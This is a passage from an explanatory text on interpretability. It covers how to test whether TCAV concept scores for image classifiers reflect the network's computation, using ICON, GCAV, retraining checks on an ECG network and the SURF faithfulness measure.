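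$$\mu^+ - \mu^- = d_{\text{red}} + (p - q)\,d_{\text{vehicle}}$$

where $d_{\text{red}}$ and $d_{\text{vehicle}}$ are the changes that redness and a vehicle cause. The vehicle term disappears only when $p = q$. Pahde and colleagues leave the separation of correlated concepts to future work.

### Removing the accompanying object

The formula gives two ways to test whether vehicles cause a gap. The researcher can remove the vehicle pictures from the concept set, which lowers $p$, or add vehicles of other colours to the comparison set, which raises $q$. If vehicles are responsible, both changes should move the score in the same direction. Removing the same number of randomly chosen pictures from the concept set instead shows how much of the change in score comes from having a smaller set.

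Neither approach works if every concept image contains the object and no available comparison image does. The researcher then has to edit the images or find new ones.

If every picture has labels for all the suspected concepts, statistics can do part of this work. Rane and colleagues developed ICON decomposition to separate correlated concepts. It calculates how much of the variance in a layer's activations each concept explains once the other concepts and the outcome are taken into account:

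1. Label every picture for each concept and for the outcome, such as "melanoma".
2. Find the combination of labels and the combination of activations that vary together most strongly. Remove them and repeat, so that each new pair is unrelated to the earlier ones. This technique is called partial least squares.
3. Within each pair, go through the labels from the largest weight to the smallest, and credit each one only with variance that the earlier labels haven't explained.
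4. Add up the credits for each concept and report the remaining variance as unexplained.

The researchers tested ICON on simulated images, where they could change one cause at a time and measure its true importance. They scored the error from 0 (exact) to 1 (complete disagreement). Two layers before the output, ICON's error was 0.34, compared with 0.52 for the best of seven other methods. One layer before the output, the figures were 0.22 and 0.39. At the output itself, an ordinary regression measure did slightly better than ICON (0.14 compared with 0.15).

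The skin-cancer experiment with the inserted microscope lens provides a test on real photographs. Rane and colleagues took a network that had never seen the lens in training and varied the correlation between lens and melanoma in the test pictures from 0.30 to 0.94. ICON gave the lens less than 1% of the importance throughout, while the share calculated from a linear classifier's accuracy rose to 12%. Across ten networks trained with the lens in 0% to 90% of the melanoma pictures, ICON's share for the lens at the output rose from about 0% to 43%, which shows that ICON doesn't always return low numbers.

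ICON again gave less than 1% to the timestamp that no network had learned, while a covariance-based CAV, which appears to be the pattern-CAV, gave it about 9%. This fits the formula above, since the timestamp often appeared with a lens that the network did use.

The researchers also tested a prediction based on ICON by retraining a network that identified binge drinkers from brain scans. The original network was right 60.0% of the time, and ICON attributed its output mainly to the participants' sex. After retraining on data in which sex and drinking were unrelated, accuracy fell to 53.3%, close to chance.

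If red and vehicles always appear together in the pictures, neither ICON nor any other calculation can determine how much of their shared variance belongs to each. ICON assigns the shared variance to the concept with the larger weight, a rule chosen to reduce false alarms. It also assumes that the layer encodes concepts linearly, and its result is a share of variance, not a TCAV score. Someone comparing sources could pool all the pictures and include the source as one of the labels. ICON would then show how much of the layer's variation is associated with the source rather than with red.

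### Changing the layer

If two sources disagree at one layer but agree at its neighbours, the disagreement is weak evidence about the concept images in general. *GCAV* (He, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) measured how much TCAV scores vary between layers, then tried to remove the variation. It used 50 pictures per concept and ten random comparison sets.

Their method compresses the CAVs from all layers to a common size and trains a network to bring CAVs for the same concept closer together. It then fuses them into one global CAV and converts that back into a vector for each layer. The table gives the mean score for zebras across layers, with the standard deviation in brackets.

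| Network | Texture | Separate CAVs | Fused CAV |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet | Striped | 0.78 (0.19) | 0.70 (0.04) |
| GoogLeNet | Zigzagged | 0.65 (0.23) | 0.50 (0.03) |
| GoogLeNet | Dotted | 0.46 (0.22) | 0.37 (0.02) |
| ResNet50V2 | Striped | 0.59 (0.07) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| ResNet50V2 | Zigzagged | 0.58 (0.05) | 0.60 (0.05) |
| MobileNetV2 | Striped | 0.60 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.02) |
| MobileNetV2 | Zigzagged | 0.62 (0.10) | 0.63 (0.03) |

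The scores became much steadier after fusion, partly because the fusion step trains on a loss that includes the variance of the TCAV scores across layers. The lower variance therefore shows that the training worked, but not that the scores are right. For zebras in MobileNetV2, the fused scores are very stable but rank zigzags slightly above stripes.

The differences between layers may also be real. A network can respond to stripes at one depth and to whole animals at another, and a single fused score would hide that. Plotting each source's score at every layer is better for finding the cause of a disagreement. Two curves that stay apart suggest that the images cause the difference, while curves that cross repeatedly suggest that the scores are unstable.

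He and colleagues also repeated a known attack, altering the "dotted" concept images so that their activations at one GoogLeNet layer moved towards those of striped images. The ordinary score for zebras at that layer rose from 0.52 to 0.96, and the fused score from 0.38 to 0.49. Averaged over layers, the ordinary score rose from 0.46 to 0.75 and the fused score from 0.37 to 0.53, so fusion reduced the effect without preventing it.

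### Retraining the network

The final check in the table repeats the comparison with newly trained copies of the same network. If web photographs produce higher scores than flat patches in every copy, the images probably cause the gap. If the order varies from copy to copy, the gap depends on the individual training run.

*Can We Trust Concept Based ECG Explanations* (2026), the heart-recording study mentioned earlier, trained a small network to detect atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in ten-second windows from 84 day-long recordings. It tested three concepts (irregular timing between beats, the proportion of abnormal beats, and closeness to a change of rhythm) at three depths in the network. It ran each of the nine combinations 200 times with newly drawn examples, then repeated the whole analysis on four more networks with different random starting points and orders of training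 data.

The researchers counted three of the nine combinations as replicating across all five networks, four as showing a significant reversal and two as inconclusive. The count of three is generous, because they required a significant effect in the same direction in all five networks, and one of the three wasn't significant in the original network. The other two, irregular timing and abnormal beats, were at the earliest depth.

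The rule for reversals was easier to meet because it required only one significant result in the opposite direction. But in each of the four reversals, at least two of the four new networks contradicted the original. The 200 runs per network did not reveal this disagreement because each set of runs measured a single trained network.

The study also changed the source of the examples, although it describes this as a control for confounding. The concept examples came first from all windows and then only from windows without atrial fibrillation. In the original network, the change reversed one of the nine results, removed the significance of another and made a third significant.

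This case study covers one network design and one collection of recordings, and it doesn't claim to show how common such reversals are. A reversal doesn't mean the original score was wrong, because two networks can reach similar accuracy in different ways, and each score may be correct for its own network. Someone auditing a single deployed classifier can skip this check, but a general claim about an architecture, such as "GoogLeNet relies on red", requires it.

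### Why all the sources can be wrong together

Sources can agree with one another and still give the wrong score. In the invented example, a set of red pictures gave a score of 1.0 for fire engines once more than a third of the pictures showed vehicles. If 40% of the red pictures in each of four sources show vehicles, and none of the comparison pictures do, all four sources will score 1.0, even though the same network scored 0.4 with flat patches. The sources agree because $p - q$ is the same in each, and a researcher can't tell from the scores that it isn't zero.

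The sources also share the comparison procedure, the layer, the fire-engine pictures and the TCAV formula, so a fault in any of these affects the scores from every source. Scores can therefore be consistent without being faithful, that is, without reflecting what the network computes. For example, a program that printed 0.9 for every set of pictures would be perfectly consistent, but its output would have no connection to the network.

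Checking correctness requires a case where the answer is known independently of TCAV. To get one, Kim and colleagues, in their original work on TCAV in the 2010s, built a dataset of captioned images and set up conditions with an approximate ground truth for the TCAV score. The scores followed this ground truth closely, and saliency maps failed to convey it to participants in a human study. This is good evidence that TCAV can measure a network's reliance on a concept under those conditions. It doesn't validate every later set of concept images, and a network trained on ordinary photographs has no such ground truth.

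FunnyBirds and the Elements dataset follow the same idea, and a researcher could build a version for red by training two copies of the classifier. In the first copy's training pictures, the researcher recolours the vehicles at random, so that colour is useless for recognising fire engines. In the second copy's pictures, only fire engines are red. The researcher then uses each source's red pictures to score red in both copies. A sound source should give red a clearly higher score in the second copy, which needs colour. If all four sources also give a score of 0.9 in the first copy, they agree on something other than red.

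That experiment tests the pictures, not the network. To test the network, the researcher can recolour the red fire engines in the class images blue and see whether the class output falls. If it barely changes, four matching scores of 0.9 are poor evidence that the network relies on red. The comparison isn't exact, because TCAV measures the effect of a tiny step while recolouring makes a large change, and a blue fire engine may change the output for other reasons. Recolouring the same vehicles in several shades of red helps show how much of the effect comes from the editing.

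### Measuring faithfulness

*Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (Kumar and Ahuja, 2026) proposes a more general test. If an explanation reflects the network's computation, we should be able to predict the network's outputs from it. The paper applies this test to methods that discover concepts automatically instead of taking them from a user's pictures. These methods give each class a list of concept directions, each with a weight for its importance.

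Their measure, Surrogate Faithfulness (SURF), predicts the output for class $i$ with a simple weighted sum:

$$\hat y_i = \sum_{k} \alpha_{i,k}\, P_{i,k}(h)$$

Here $h$ is the picture's representation at the final layer, $P_{i,k}(h)$ is how strongly concept $k$ is present in it, and $\alpha_{i,k}$ is the concept's importance. SURF then compares the predictions with the network's real outputs for all classes, using two error measures. One uses the logits, and the other uses the probabilities and runs from 0 (a perfect match) to 1 (no overlap).

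The sum is deliberately simple. Some earlier measures passed the concepts through another neural network before predicting the output, and that network could make up for a poor explanation. Others deleted a concept and measured the drop in accuracy. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows how to delete a concept completely without affecting others, and that the altered activations may be unlike anything the network normally processes. Both objections also apply to erasing or recolouring a concept in the class images, which is a reason for some caution about that evidence.

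They checked the measures with three explanations whose order of quality was known. The best, a perfect explanation, used the weights of the network's own final layer. The second kept the directions but randomised the importances, and the third randomised both. SURF's probability error, from best to worst explanation, was 0.000, 0.862 and 0.883. One older measure gave a perfect result even with random importances, because it never used them. Another measure matched the network's top class for 9% of the pictures with the perfect explanation and 98% with the fully random one.

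The researchers then applied SURF to seven concept-discovery methods, with five concepts per class. On a ResNet-50 that sorts pictures of objects, the best method had a probability error of 0.195 and the worst 0.932. One method, ICE, predicted the network's top class for 98.9% of the pictures but still had an error of 0.628, so a method can agree with the network on the top class and still have large errors in the rest of the output. The researchers conclude that none of the methods is faithful, although the range of errors suggests that some are much closer than others.

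SURF can't evaluate a TCAV score for red because it works only at a network's final layer and needs a set of concepts that together predict the output, whereas TCAV scores one concept at a time. But the check with randomised explanations is easy to adapt. The researcher can replace the trained network with one that has random weights and rerun TCAV with every image source. A network that has learned nothing can't rely on red to recognise fire engines, so if the sources still agree on a high score for red, and random CAVs don't score equally high, the agreement must come from the images or the procedure.
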